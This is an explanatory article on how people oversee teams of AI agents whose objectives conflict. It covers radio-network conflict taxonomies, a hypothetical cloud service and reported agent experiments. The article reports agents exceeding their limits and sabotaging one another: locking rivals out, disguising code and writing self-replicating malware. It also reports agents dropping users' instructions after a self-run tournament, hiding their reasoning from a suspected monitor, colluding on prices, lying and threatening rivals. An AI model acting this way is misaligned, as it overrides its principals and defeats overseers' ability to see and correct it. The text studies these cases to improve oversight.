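# Human oversight of AI agent teams with conflicting objectives

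## What counts as a conflict between agents on the same team?

An AI agent is a software system that pursues an assigned objective over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a company's databases, with limited human direction. Organisations now run several agents side by side, and the agents' objectives can conflict. For example, one agent may have to lower a bill while another has to keep a service fast. Human oversight of agent teams concerns how people notice such conflicts, decide which trade-offs to make, and keep the power to stop or correct the agents. It also covers teams with no visible conflict, because the agents may have settled one among themselves or nobody may be measuring the damage.

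*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's work as a loop. The agent receives a high-level goal from a person, breaks it into sub-tasks, acts through tools or other agents, observes the results and revises its plan until it reaches the goal or a stopping condition. The paper's definition also requires human oversight to be far less frequent than the agent's actions. This matters for conflicts because two agents can undo each other's work many times between human checks.

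An agent's principal is the person or department it acts for and takes instructions from. The operator is the person who watches the team at work and can redirect or stop it. One person may be both in a small firm, but in a large one the finance department may set an agent's objective while an engineer operates the team. Some teams also have a managing agent (engineers often say "orchestrator"), which divides work among other agents, tracks them and may settle disputes between them. Syed and colleagues list cascading failures and confusion about authority as weaknesses of teams with such a hierarchy, and convergence on a wrong view as a weakness of teams of equals.

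*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives some reasons a single principal might run several agents instead of one agent with all the objectives. Parts of a task may have to run separately and at the same time, one agent in charge of everything may face an intractably complex problem, and a second agent can carry on if the first fails. Another reason, probably as important inside companies, is that each department adopts an agent for its own work. These agents then interact because the departments already shared a codebase, a budget or a running service. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) gives the example of an AI developer's main code repository, in which many agents work at once.

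### An invented example: the cloud service

A hypothetical company runs an online service on rented servers and has three agents to look after it. The cost agent acts for the finance department. Its objective is to lower the monthly bill, and it can shut down servers and change how long the company stores data. The reliability agent acts for the operations department. Its objective is to keep the service available and fast, and it can start servers and redirect traffic. The security agent acts for the security department. Its objective is to find intrusions and close weaknesses, and it can install updates, restart servers and read the logs, which record who did what on the system. One engineer, the operator, watches all three. In what follows, none of the agents malfunctions, and each department has asked for something sensible.

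### Direct, indirect and hidden conflict

Mobile-network engineers have worked with a similar arrangement for some years and have classified the conflicts that arise. In an Open Radio Access Network (Open RAN or O-RAN), a shared controller manages the base stations and runs independent control programs called xApps, which may come from different vendors. Each xApp adjusts certain settings, such as transmit power or antenna tilt, to improve its own measures of performance, such as energy use or the rate of dropped calls. According to *Detection and mitigation of indirect conflicts between xApps* (2023), the specifications of the O-RAN Alliance, the industry body behind the architecture, distinguish direct, indirect and implicit (hidden) conflicts.

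In a direct conflict, two agents try to set the same thing to different values. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates a common case in radio networks, where one program raises transmit power to help users with weak signals and another lowers it to save energy. In the cloud service, the cost agent and the reliability agent both set the number of servers. The cost agent shuts down idle servers, the reliability agent restarts them to restore the reserve, and the cycle repeats through the night.

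Access to the same setting is a looser and worse criterion for conflict. In *xApp-Level Conflict Mitigation in O-RAN, a Mobility Driven Energy Saving Case*, Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2024) counted any overlap between two programs' settings as a direct conflict, whereas the definition in their triage paper requires incompatible requests. Agents in one codebase can edit nearly all the same files, mostly without trouble, so the looser criterion would overwhelm an operator with false alarms. Even incompatible requests can be harmless. In an example from the triage paper, the coverage program requests one decibel more power and the energy-saving program requests one decibel less. If the signal is well above its required minimum, the controller allows both requests and they cancel out. If the signal is well below the minimum, the controller blocks the reduction.

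Direct conflicts are the easiest to detect, because a program can find them by comparing requests. O-RAN Software Community's *Conflict Management via E2 Guidance* (2023) describes such a program and gives the example of two xApps that push a phone back and forth between two cells. According to *Conflict Mitigation Framework and Conflict Detection in O-RAN Near-RT RIC* (2023), an xApp in an undetected direct conflict may also draw wrong conclusions about the effect of its own decision. Similarly, the reliability agent could infer that extra servers do not speed up the service, when the cost agent had removed them before they could help.

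An indirect conflict arises when two agents change different things that affect the same outcome in opposite ways. In the usual radio example, one xApp changes the tilt of an antenna, while another changes an offset that makes phones more or less likely to connect to a cell. Both changes move the boundary at which a phone switches from one cell to the next, so the boundary fluctuates as each xApp reacts to the other. In the cloud service, the security agent restarts servers in batches to install updates, while the cost agent has cut the number of servers. Either action alone would leave enough capacity, but together they slow the service, which harms the reliability agent's objective even though that agent took no part. Comparing the two requests would not have exposed the conflict, because they concern different settings and someone would also need to know that both affect speed.

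In a hidden conflict, one agent's success harms another objective through a link that nobody has mapped. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, describe a load-balancing program that moves users from a crowded cell to its neighbours while an energy-saving program, with no information about the move, lowers the neighbours' power. The users get a weak signal and their connections fail. In the cloud, the harm takes longer to appear. The cost agent reduces the company's bill by shortening the time it stores logs. Weeks later, an intruder returns through an account compromised long before, and the security agent misses the intrusion because the log entries that would have revealed it no longer exist.

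In the 2024 paper's formal version, the boundary between indirect and hidden conflict depends on what people know. Let $k$ be a measure that belongs to agent B, and let $P_k$ be the set of settings known to affect $k$. Suppose agent A changes a setting $p$ that B does not control, and $k$ gets worse. The conflict is indirect if $p \in P_k$ and implicit, or hidden, if $p \notin P_k$. Once somebody adds $p$ to $P_k$, the next occurrence counts as indirect. The collision between log storage and intrusion detection, for example, is hidden in a company until someone there recognizes the link, and later occurrences are indirect.

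Researchers don't use these terms consistently. In the same paper, Wadud and colleagues complain that others call a conflict implicit when the Alliance's specification would make it indirect, and in *AI-Powered Conflict Management* they find the Alliance's own definitions hard to tell apart. The different definitions do agree on how each kind of conflict can be found, which is what matters to an operator. A register of who controls which setting is enough to find possible direct conflicts. Finding indirect ones also takes a map of known effects, and hidden ones can be found only while the system runs.

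Wadud and colleagues also turned the classification into a procedure. When a measure falls below its threshold, the controller looks up which setting changed and which program changed it:

- If the program that owns the measure made the change itself, there is no conflict.
- If another program made it and both control the setting, the conflict is direct.
- If the setting belongs to the known group for that measure, the conflict is indirect.
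- Anything left over is implicit.

With a model of five made-up xApps, the procedure classified every case correctly in about half a millisecond. But the researchers had specified the model's links themselves, so the perfect score is little evidence of how the procedure would perform on a live system. The remainder category would presumably also include coincidences, such as a surge of traffic just after an innocent change. A more serious limit for oversight is that the procedure starts only when a measure degrades. In the log example no measure degrades, because a missed intrusion leaves the security agent's count of detected intrusions unchanged. No agent objects and no alarm sounds, so the team appears to agree whether or not its objectives are compatible.

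Applying the scheme to AI agents also calls for caution because an agent with a command line, unlike an xApp, has no declared list of settings. Even with such a list, the combinations multiply quickly. Wadud and colleagues put the number of adjustable parameters at more than 2,000 per cell, and calculate that 20 programs sharing just five of them produce about 10,000 entries to check in every control interval. An agent with a command line can change whatever its permissions reach, by means its principal did not foresee, so any map of its effects will have more gaps, and hidden conflicts will probably make up a larger share of the total.

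Conflicts can also occur between levels of a hierarchy. *COMIX* (2025) calls these vertical conflicts and gives the example of an xApp that contradicts the policy of an application above it. An agent team has a vertical conflict when, for instance, the managing agent plans a month of low spending but the reliability agent keeps buying capacity.

### Where conflicts come from

An operator who has found a conflict still needs to know why it exists, because the remedy for one source does nothing for another.

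Some conflicts come from incompatible instructions. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* (2026) adds these to the radio scheme as a class called "policy conflict". A policy conflict persists whichever programs do the work, because the performance targets cause it. Suppose the security department orders the company to keep every log, and the finance department sets a storage limit too low to hold them. Someone has to rewrite one of the instructions, because a more capable agent would face the same conflict, and merging the two departments' agents would produce one agent with contradictory instructions. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which agents had incompatible orders to convert one codebase into different programming languages.

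Some instructions conflict only because resources are scarce. With a larger budget, the company could afford both spare servers and long log storage. Hammond and colleagues treat such cases as social dilemmas, in which each party's interests diverge from the collective good. In their small-scale example, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. This serves the user but leaves no tables for other diners. The remedy for conflicts over scarce resources is to provide more of the resource or to set allocations that the agents cannot exceed.

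Agents that serve different principals can conflict even when each does exactly what its own principal wants. Hammond and colleagues argue that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, does not prevent conflict if each agent is aligned with a different party and the parties' interests diverge. In the cloud service, finance and security disagreed about log storage before either had an agent. Their agents now carry on the disagreement faster, and often out of sight of the two department heads who would once have argued it out. The engineer on shift can stop an agent but may have no authority to decide between departments, so the case calls for escalation, which means passing the decision from the agents to a person, in this case one who has that authority. The sources of conflict often combine. The dispute over logs involves both separate principals and a limited budget,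 and a bigger budget might end it without anyone settling whose objective comes first.

Finally, an organisation may build in a conflict on purpose by having one agent write code and another look for faults in it. The coding agent's objective is to finish the feature, and every fault the reviewer finds delays it. An operator under pressure may be inclined to remove this conflict, which looks like waste in a log of agent activity, by giving both agents the common objective of delivering on time. That would end the disputes but leave the faults in the code, with no agent assigned to look for them. The reviewer's approval is informative only if it could have refused and had an objective that would sometimes lead it to do so.

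Several methods for making AI itself safer depend on the same opposition. Hammond and colleagues name adversarial training, in which one system searches for inputs that make another fail, and scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people check the work of other AI systems. Both may become insufficient if the systems learn to cooperate without people's knowledge. Training agents to be good team members can therefore have a drawback, because deference, though convenient in a subordinate, is a defect in a reviewer. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents joined forces during a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anderson reports OpenAI's view that training the agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to their deference to other agents in the attack.

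Even a designed dispute should end at some point. A limit on review rounds, or a person who settles the dispute once the limit is reached, can end one argument while leaving the two objectives opposed for the next.

### Miscoordination and collusion

Agents on a team can also fail without any conflict of objectives. Hammond and colleagues use the term miscoordination for cases where agents share a goal but work together badly. By their definition, agents share a goal only if they rank all outcomes identically, so two agents that each seek the same prize for themselves do not share one. In the cloud service, two copies of the reliability agent might both detect a slowdown and start extra servers, leaving the company with twice as many as it needs. The researchers demonstrated miscoordination by training two GPT-3.5 models, one on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency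 vehicles and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. This shows that agents with a common goal can still fail, but it does not indicate how often present-day agents miscoordinate, because the models are old and were trained to be incompatible.

Agents that share an objective can usually resolve miscoordination by communicating, because when one announces its plan, the others have no reason to disbelieve it or deviate from it. Agents with different objectives may have reason to do either. For this reason, Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to decrease as AI systems become more capable, while greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse.

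Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" differently from the radio engineers. They mean an outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when the agents' goals differ but are not completely opposed. The Pareto frontier is the set of options where no objective can improve without another getting worse. On this definition, the cost and reliability agents are no longer in conflict once they agree on a server count on the frontier. But the frontier ranges from an expensive service that never fails to a cheap one that barely works, and the company may find the agents' choice unacceptable. Choosing a point requires a trade-off rule, which states how much of one objective the organisation will give up for another. Oversight has to cover that choice too, so the wider sense of conflict, in which the objectives themselves compete, suits it better.

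Collusion is cooperation that the organisation does not want. It is often secret and harms somebody else. Hammond and colleagues note that it may be hard to say that simpler systems intend to collude, and that agents can collude even when their developers never meant them to. For example, an author agent and a reviewer agent would both finish sooner if they approved each other's changes without checking them. This may harm an absent party, someone whom the agents' work affects but no agent represents, such as a customer whose data is exposed by faulty code.

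The same message between two agents can solve a problem in one team and be collusion in another. Two reliability agents can avoid buying servers twice by telling each other what they are about to do. But if an author agent tells its reviewer which parts to skip, the review no longer works as a check. To tell the difference, an operator reading the messages needs to know which agents the organisation meant to keep independent.

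## What do agents do when a conflict is left to them?

The most direct evidence comes from *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The paper includes the codebase experiment that Anderson describes. In each episode, three copies of one Claude model ran on separate virtual machines (computers simulated in software). A fourth virtual machine held an application's backend (its server-side code), written in Python. The researchers told one agent to migrate the backend to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. None of the agents knew at the start that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

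The three agents had incompatible instructions. Each had to replace the same backend, so none could finish without undoing the others' work. Anthropic doesn't mention anyone in the experiment who could have changed the instructions. The agents also had administrator rights on the shared machine, so they could remove one another's access.

With every model, the agents soon treated the interference as deliberate. An agent that finds its work replaced by a program in another language has some reason to suspect an attack. The agents then sabotaged one another while protecting their own work, although nobody had told them to fight. They shut rivals out of the machine, repeatedly stopped rivals' programs and disguised their own code, sometimes as the work of another agent. Anthropic describes some of this code as self-replicating malware.

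At least one agent considered that its rivals might be legitimate. An instance of Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's stronger models, wrote in its reasoning that removing the others' access was "very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues". It weighed this against an endless struggle that would leave the live system unusable. The agent could justify force as good for the whole service while also clearing the way for its own migration. An engineer under pressure might find that argument plausible, which makes this behaviour harder to rule out than plain malice.

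### How the episodes ended

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. It does not report how many migrations the agents completed, so the right-hand column of the table lists what each outcome's definition implies for the three users.

| Outcome | Definition | Consequence for the users' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | One agent settles the conflict by locking the others out | The agent that locked the others out can carry on |
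| Passivity | All but one agent refuse to take part any longer | The agent that persists can carry on |
| Truce | All agents agree to a resolution, by standing down or by some other mechanism | Depends on the terms |
| Not settled | None of the above happens | No migration is safe from the other agents |

Outcomes differed greatly between models. With Mythos 5, which Anthropic described in June 2026 as its most capable model to date, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 mostly settled within two hours. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens of conflicts unresolved. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026) reports that 61% of episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and 60% with Opus 4.6 ended by force. Hyrax sells checks on AI-written code and its figures are second-hand, but they fit Anthropic's description.

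The differences between models are the most dependable result because the task and the machines stayed the same. For the two oldest models, the comparison suggests that agents become more peaceful as they become more capable. This doesn't establish a general trend, because the truce category records only how an episode ended. In some of the Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 episodes that Anthropic counts as truces, one agent first won by force, then reversed what it had done and made peace. Anthropic's researchers write that models of this class "often" locked the others out before resolving the conflict productively, but they don't say how often.

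A lockout can do harm even if the agent later apologises. If the cost agent in the cloud service locked the security agent out for half an hour and then restored its access, an intruder could have entered in the meantime without the security agent noticing. A count of final outcomes would still show a truce, so an operator would also need to know how long the lockout lasted and what the excluded agent was supposed to be doing.

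Anthropic attributes successful coordination partly to the ability to consider other agents' goals and likely reactions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do this and kept escalating. Carrying out a plan is a separate skill, and a model that is better at it can also take forceful action sooner. An agent strong in both might therefore lock out its rivals and negotiate with them within the same hour. The experiment can't isolate the effect of capability because the models also differ in their training, but it does show that an organisation can't rely on a model upgrade to prevent sabotage.

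In many of the truces, the agents behaved much as an operator would want. They recognized that the others had conflicting orders, removed their sabotage, and left messages in the codebase to apologize and explain the conflict. They also asked for a person to intervene, which amounts to escalation, although it came after the damage. One Opus 4.8 instance wrote that its peers had behaved with integrity and that it had behaved badly.

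### The tournament

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled the conflict differently, by holding a tournament. They compared the application's performance in each of the three languages, and the winner kept the codebase.

Anthropic quotes the reasoning of a Rust agent that proposed such a contest. The agent planned to ask everyone to agree on an objective, verifiable criterion, and it expected Rust to win. It called the proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled" and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which means choosing a measure for the result it will give. The Go and TypeScript agents lost, conceded the codebase to the Rust agent, and abandoned their users' instructions.

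The agents may have run the tests honestly, but their choice of what to test biased the result toward Rust, which programmers often choose for its speed. A user might have asked for TypeScript because the company's developers already know it, or for Go because the company's other services use it. A performance test measures neither advantage. If the agents had scored each version by how many employees could maintain it, a different language might have won. In effect, the agents adopted a trade-off rule that counted only performance, without asking the people who would have to maintain the code.

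According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, the delegation failed even though the agents reached a truce, because their agreement dropped the requirements of two of the three users. The users had delegated a task without authorizing the agents to abandon it to end the conflict. A lawyer needs the client's consent to settle, however reasonable the terms, and likewise the Go agent's concession doesn't count as consent from the person who asked for Go.

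The agents also lacked the information to make the decision well. Each had been told to use a certain language, but not necessarily why. An agent can't judge what its user would lose by a concession if it doesn't know the user's reasons. Someone responsible for all three migrations could have asked the users, and might have found that one request was a firm requirement and another a passing preference.

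The tournament still had advantages over the alternatives. It ended the sabotage, and the test results would help anyone who had to choose between the languages. If the agents had refused to concede, the backend might have stayed unusable for the rest of the episode. They went wrong when they acted on the result instead of stopping after the tests, reporting to their users and letting them decide.

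The 98% figure therefore combines truces in which the agents stood down and asked for a person with truces in which they settled the conflict themselves by holding a tournament and accepting its result. Only the first kind returns the decision to the organisation. Anthropic does not say what share of the truces were of each kind.

A similar agreement could be hard to notice in the cloud service. Suppose the cost agent and the security agent disagree about how long to keep logs. The cost agent proposes comparing the price of storage with the number of intrusions that old logs have revealed. Old logs have never revealed one at this company, so the comparison favors a short storage period. The security agent concedes, and the dispute disappears from the operator's screen. The head of security wanted the logs in case such an intrusion occurred, and may learn of the agreement only when one does.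 An operator who read the agents' messages would see a fair-sounding proposal and a gracious reply, but might not see whether the cost agent had expected to win. The Rust agent, for example, expressed that expectation in its private reasoning.

### A conflict made for the test

Repeating an episode 120 times gives a fairly precise estimate of how often Mythos 5 ends this particular conflict in a truce, but not of how often agents fight in ordinary use. The researchers planted the conflict and granted the administrator rights, and *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that these two conditions rarely coincide in normal work. The commentary seems right to treat the experiment as something close to a stress test, which can show how a conflict escalates and ends once it has begun.

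The experiment also differed from a well-designed team in other ways. The agents didn't know about one another, and no agent managed them. According to the commentary, an orchestrator with real control could have set the language before work began, leaving nothing to fight over. A sensible organisation would probably also have given each agent narrower access. Anthropic reports comparisons between models but not between levels of access or information, so the results don't show which of these precautions would have done most to prevent the sabotage. A useful follow-up would be to tell the agents about one another at the start and change nothing else.

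All three agents in an episode were also copies of one model, and it is hard to say whether this made a truce more or less likely. Copies may find one another's messages easy to interpret and their arguments persuasive, which would help them agree. But Anthropic also found that agents built on the same model tend to act alike in the same situation, so they may all escalate at once. A company whose departments buy agents from different developers cannot assume that those agents would reach a truce 98% of the time, or that they would fight as fiercely as the older Claude models.

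Anthropic tested its own models and published the results in a research post, without a formal paper or the code. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how the researchers classified episodes, such as whether an agent that stopped work had agreed to a truce or given up. This matters less for the finding that sabotage occurred, since a few clear examples are enough to establish it.

Security specialists who commented on the experiment were mostly unsurprised. In TechRadar's *Why are ‘paranoid’ Claude agents launching a turf war*, Seemant Sehgal, who runs the security company BreachLock, calls conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act. Several of the people quoted, including Sehgal, sell security services, and their comments are opinion rather than further evidence. Jeremiah Fowler, a researcher at Black Hills Information Security,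 argues more specifically that two agents could cause a security incident just because neither understands the other's intent or authority. His explanation fits the start of the experiment, when each agent mistook its rivals' work for obstruction.

### A conflict nobody planned

Anthropic had already seen something similar happen by accident. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on pre-release tests, describes a case from the company's internal use. Mythos 5 agents were solving mathematics problems, and a fault in the software that ran them sometimes started several in the same work directory, where they shared files, tools and a limit on how many requests they could make. Many of the agents ended the processes of others in their directory and tried to protect their own, and some used disguises and decoys.

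These agents came into conflict over limited resources, which they had in common but had not been told to share. Their instructions were compatible, and an operator who checked them for contradictions would have found none. One agent's answer to a mathematics problem does not interfere with another's, and the agents would presumably have worked without trouble in separate directories.

Some agents also wrongly concluded that an automatic filter was scanning their reasoning for certain words and shutting them down, so they decided to write in what they called a "disguised vocabulary". This may be worse for oversight than the fight itself. Operators often rely on an agent's written reasoning to find out what it is doing, and the fight led some agents to make that reasoning harder to read.

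Anthropic calls such conflicts "very rare" and reports only this one case. Its monitoring, which covers most internal use of the model, found agents ending each other's processes even less often than other misconduct that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The low overall rate is reassuring, but it is less informative about what agents do when they conflict. Most of the monitored outputs presumably came from agents with no rival in their workspace, whereas many of the agents in the one faulty setup fought each other.

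Mythos 5 reached a truce in nearly all its episodes in the August experiment, but Anthropic reports no truce among the mathematics agents, which ran on the same model. One possible explanation is that these agents took their rivals for extra copies of a program, since some of them wrote scripts to remove duplicates, and so had no reason to negotiate. If so, a model's good record in one kind of conflict is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

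This accident may have prompted the August experiment. Anthropic used the phrase "turf war" for both and says that behaviour in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but it does not identify the incident.

The system card also describes a smaller case, in which an agent had to choose between a person and its supervising agent. The person had told the agents not to edit a job that was already running, and both the supervisor and its subordinate had acknowledged this in writing. The supervisor still gave an instruction that the subordinate cited as approval to edit the job. There was no open conflict, because the subordinate wrongly followed the supervisor instead of the person. Anthropic lists this among cases where Mythos 5 interpreted its permissions too broadly, which it found in fewer than 0.01% of outputs.

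### Does communication reduce conflict?

In the migration experiment, the agents made peace once they understood that the others had conflicting orders. Anthropic reports no comparison between episodes with and without a channel for messages, so it is unclear whether one would have prevented the fight. The models that communicated well may also have been better at handling conflict in general.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) made that comparison in a much simpler setting. Pairs of AI agents played ten-round games, each choosing A or B in every round. In one game, the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earns 3 points if both choose A and 1 point if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one that chose B earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each agent therefore earns more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both earn more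 if both choose A than if both choose B. The researchers also used three games with different incentives, including one in which the agents' interests largely coincide.

In half of the games, each agent could send one sentence before every round. The messages were "cheap talk", meaning that they cost nothing and bound nobody. Both agents wrote before seeing the other's message, and nothing required them to tell the truth. The researchers then measured how often an agent changed its choice from one round to the next:

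$$S = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{t=2}^{10} \mathbf{1}\{a_t \neq a_{t-1}\}$$

Here $a_t$ is the agent's choice in round $t$, and the sum counts the rounds in which the choice differs from the previous one. An agent that chose independently each round, with a fixed probability $p$ of choosing A, would switch at an average rate of $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. The agents switched 63.8% of the time without messages, so many were alternating between A and B, even in games where this lowered their scores. With messages, the rate fell to 18.9%.

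Steadier behaviour isn't necessarily better, because two agents that choose B in every round also count as perfectly steady. But messages also made it 26 to 30 percentage points more common for both agents to choose A, depending on the game, and raised the average payoff in all four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the incentive to exploit the other agent is strongest, switching fell by about 46 points.

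The benefit was uneven across the 96 combinations of model, game and setting that Lorè and colleagues tested. Messages made the agents clearly steadier in 71 combinations and clearly less steady in five, all five of which presented the game as a social or team situation. The average also depends heavily on two of the four models, whose switching rates fell by 83 and 74 points, while the other two models' rates fell by about 15 and 8. A company that added a message channel because of the average could therefore see little change with its own agents.

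The study gives some reason to expect that messages help agents settle into a pattern that benefits both, but it is only indirect evidence about a dispute over a codebase. All four models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and the agents had only two options, neither of which resembled locking a colleague out of a server. The effect can disappear even in a similar game. When Anthropic ran a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all betrayed one another at the same time.

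The points in these games also belong to the agents, so a higher joint payoff is a success by definition, which it may not be in a company. When Anthropic gave competing sellers a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices, which served the sellers at the expense of any buyers. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* concludes that communication strengthens whatever the agents' local objectives favour. Messages therefore help the team do its work when those objectives match what the users asked for, but take it further from the users' instructions when they don't. The tournament fits this account well, since the agents could hardly have arranged it without communicating.

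### Avoiding one another

Agents can sometimes avoid conflict by dividing up the work. In another experiment, Anthropic told groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game together over 12 hours, with a shared forum and code repository. These agents had a common goal, but their code changes could still conflict. In the groups of 80, agents running Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but the groups accepted very few of them. The proposals often conflicted with one another, and the agents then abandoned them.

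Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5 edited a fair amount of one another's code and still got most of their changes accepted. Working separately can be sensible, but only when the job divides into separate parts. Three agents each told to rewrite the same backend in a different language can't work this way. Working separately also doesn't help with indirect conflict, where the agents are already changing different things.

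Appointing one agent as chief executive and telling the others to take assignments from it made little difference to the games, which were poor in every arrangement. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that this chief executive's authority came only from a prompt. A managing agent that could refuse changes or stop other agents might settle conflicts better, but the experiment didn't test one.

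### Training for firmness or for cooperation

Developers could also try to train agents to handle conflict better, but the qualities they want are in tension. Anderson argues that an agent should keep to its assigned goal when other agents try to draw it into something harmful, but not pursue that goal so hard that it attacks them. Rewarding an agent for its own share of a group's success could encourage it to claim credit falsely, or to hide its contributions so that others can't take credit for them. Training agents through competition could lead them to exploit one another.

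In Vending Bench Arena, a test in which AI agents compete in business, Anthropic's Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed this to business-specific training and to training meant to help Claude resist hostile agents, and that the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. He adds that pressure to resist exploitation by other agents may make an agent more committed to its current goal and so less willing to accept correction from people.

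## What do operators need to see?

To act on a conflict between agents, an operator first has to notice it and understand what each side stands to lose, which takes five kinds of information. The table applies them to the cloud service, with invented details.

| Information | In the cloud service | What the operator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent's objective and principal | The cost agent has to lower the bill and acts for finance | Tell a conflict from a malfunction, and know whom to ask |
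| The owner of each shared resource | The security department owns the logs | Know whose consent a change needs |
| The agent behind each change | The cost agent cut log storage from twelve months to one | Correct the right agent |
| The links between objectives | Intrusion detection depends on old logs | Find indirect conflicts before they do damage |
| What a settlement gave up | Eleven months of logs, for a saving of $900 a month | Judge whether the trade was worth it |

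*MPAC* (2026), which proposes a protocol for agents with different principals, gives an example that shows why operators need to see each agent's objective and principal. Alice's agent works on security and is repairing a fault in how a program checks whether a login has expired. Bob's agent works on code quality and is reorganising the login code to remove duplication. Both edit the same two files at the same time. Neither agent reports to the other, and neither Alice nor Bob has authority over the other's agent. From the edits alone, an operator would see two agents improving the same code. If the operator could also see the agents' objectives and principals, they could ask whether Bob's agent might delete the repair as a duplicate, and would know to consult both Alice and Bob.

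Ownership is easy to confuse with permission. In Anthropic's migration experiment, a list of permissions would have shown that three agents were equally able to replace the backend, but not who owned it.

The links between objectives are harder to supply, because somebody has to discover them. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2026) propose describing each agent by its "state footprint", everything it reads and writes. They argue that because current orchestrators don't track this, agents working in parallel interfere with one another even in simple coding tasks. One agent may overwrite another's change, for instance, or act on outdated data. They aim to give agent teams guarantees like those of a database, but footprints would also help an operator. In the cloud service, the cost agent deletes old log entries that the security agent reads. Comparing the two footprints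 could reveal that link weeks before the missed intrusion.

It would do so only if the security agent had already read old entries, and an agent that consults them only after a break-in might not have. Footprints also miss links that run through the service itself. For example, the service slows down when the security agent's restarts coincide with the cost agent's cuts, but footprints don't show this link because neither agent has to read anything the other writes.

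Recording what a settlement gave up is difficult for a different reason. The rejected option never happened, so an engineer inspecting the codebase after the tournament in Anthropic's experiment would find a working Rust backend and no sign of what the Go and TypeScript users had lost. Somebody has to write down the rejected options when the settlement is made, and ask the losing principals what those options were worth to them.

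### Why a full activity log is not enough

In practice, even a log of everything the agents did covers little of this beyond which agent made each change. It can be wrong about that if several agents share an account or if one disguises its code as another's, as some did in the migration experiment. The objectives are in the agents' instructions, which the log may not include. The owners may be named only in a company policy, or nowhere.

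An operator could read the log entry "cost agent set log storage to 30 days" without suspecting a conflict, even though the entry is accurate and complete. To recognise the conflict, the operator would already have to know that the security agent relies on entries more than 30 days old. Recording more actions wouldn't help, because that reliance isn't an action.

Operators may also be unable to see some of the agents' work. The Agent-to-Agent protocol is a standard way for one agent to ask another to do a job. According to *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026), its central design choice is opaque execution, meaning that the requesting agent receives progress reports and results while the other agent's internal workings stay private. This lets companies connect their agents without exposing how they work. But the paper lists as an open question how to diagnose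 a coordination failure when the task's status doesn't explain it.

Operators still need logs to work out afterwards what happened. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems and used them at work. One wanted a record of what information the agents fetched and why, how they picked their tools, and how they interacted. Another wanted to see what information an agent has each time it makes a decision, because errors could enter there. These records would help someone trace a known fault, but an operator who hasn't noticed a conflict doesn't know which part of the log to open.

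### OrchVis: goals before actions

Zhou (2025), in *OrchVis*, describes a display that leads with the goals and keeps the actions in the background. The paper's example is a trip to San Francisco, and the system handles it as follows:

1. The user describes the trip in ordinary language. A managing agent breaks the request into a hierarchy of goals, with the flight, the hotel and the itinerary at the top. The user can edit the goals and their constraints before any work begins.
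2. A component called the goal parser attaches conditions to each goal that a computer can check. For a flight, the conditions might be a confirmed ticket and a price under $400.
3. The managing agent assigns the goals to specialised agents, by comparing what each task requires with each agent's tools and past performance. The display hides this step unless the user asks for it.
4. While the agents work, a verifier tests the conditions and flags any goals that conflict. In the example, the outbound flight clashes with an evening show.
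5. The managing agent pauses only the affected branches of the plan, and the other agents carry on. A panel opens that shows which goals and agents are in conflict and suggests repairs, with the predicted progress, risk and cost of each.
6. The user compares the repairs and accepts one, or rejects them all, in which case the system generates new ones.

This supplies several rows of the table. The user can see what each agent is trying to achieve, which goals conflict, and roughly what each repair would sacrifice, without reading a list of actions. An operator of the cloud service would probably find a flagged conflict between "log storage under budget" and "logs kept for twelve months" far easier to understand than the log entry about 30 days.

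The verifier can find that clash only if somebody has written both conditions down. If the security department never specified how long it needs the logs, the cost agent's change passes every test. Zhou also recommends hiding the actions taken toward a goal once the agents have achieved it, which would give the operator even less reason to look. OrchVis therefore suits conflicts between stated objectives but offers little protection when an objective is unstated.

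The travel example also has only one principal, the traveller, who wrote every goal and may drop any of them. In the cloud service, three departments would have to contribute conditions to one hierarchy, and an operator who edited the security department's condition would be overruling that department. Zhou's display doesn't show whether a person who can choose a repair has the right to do so.

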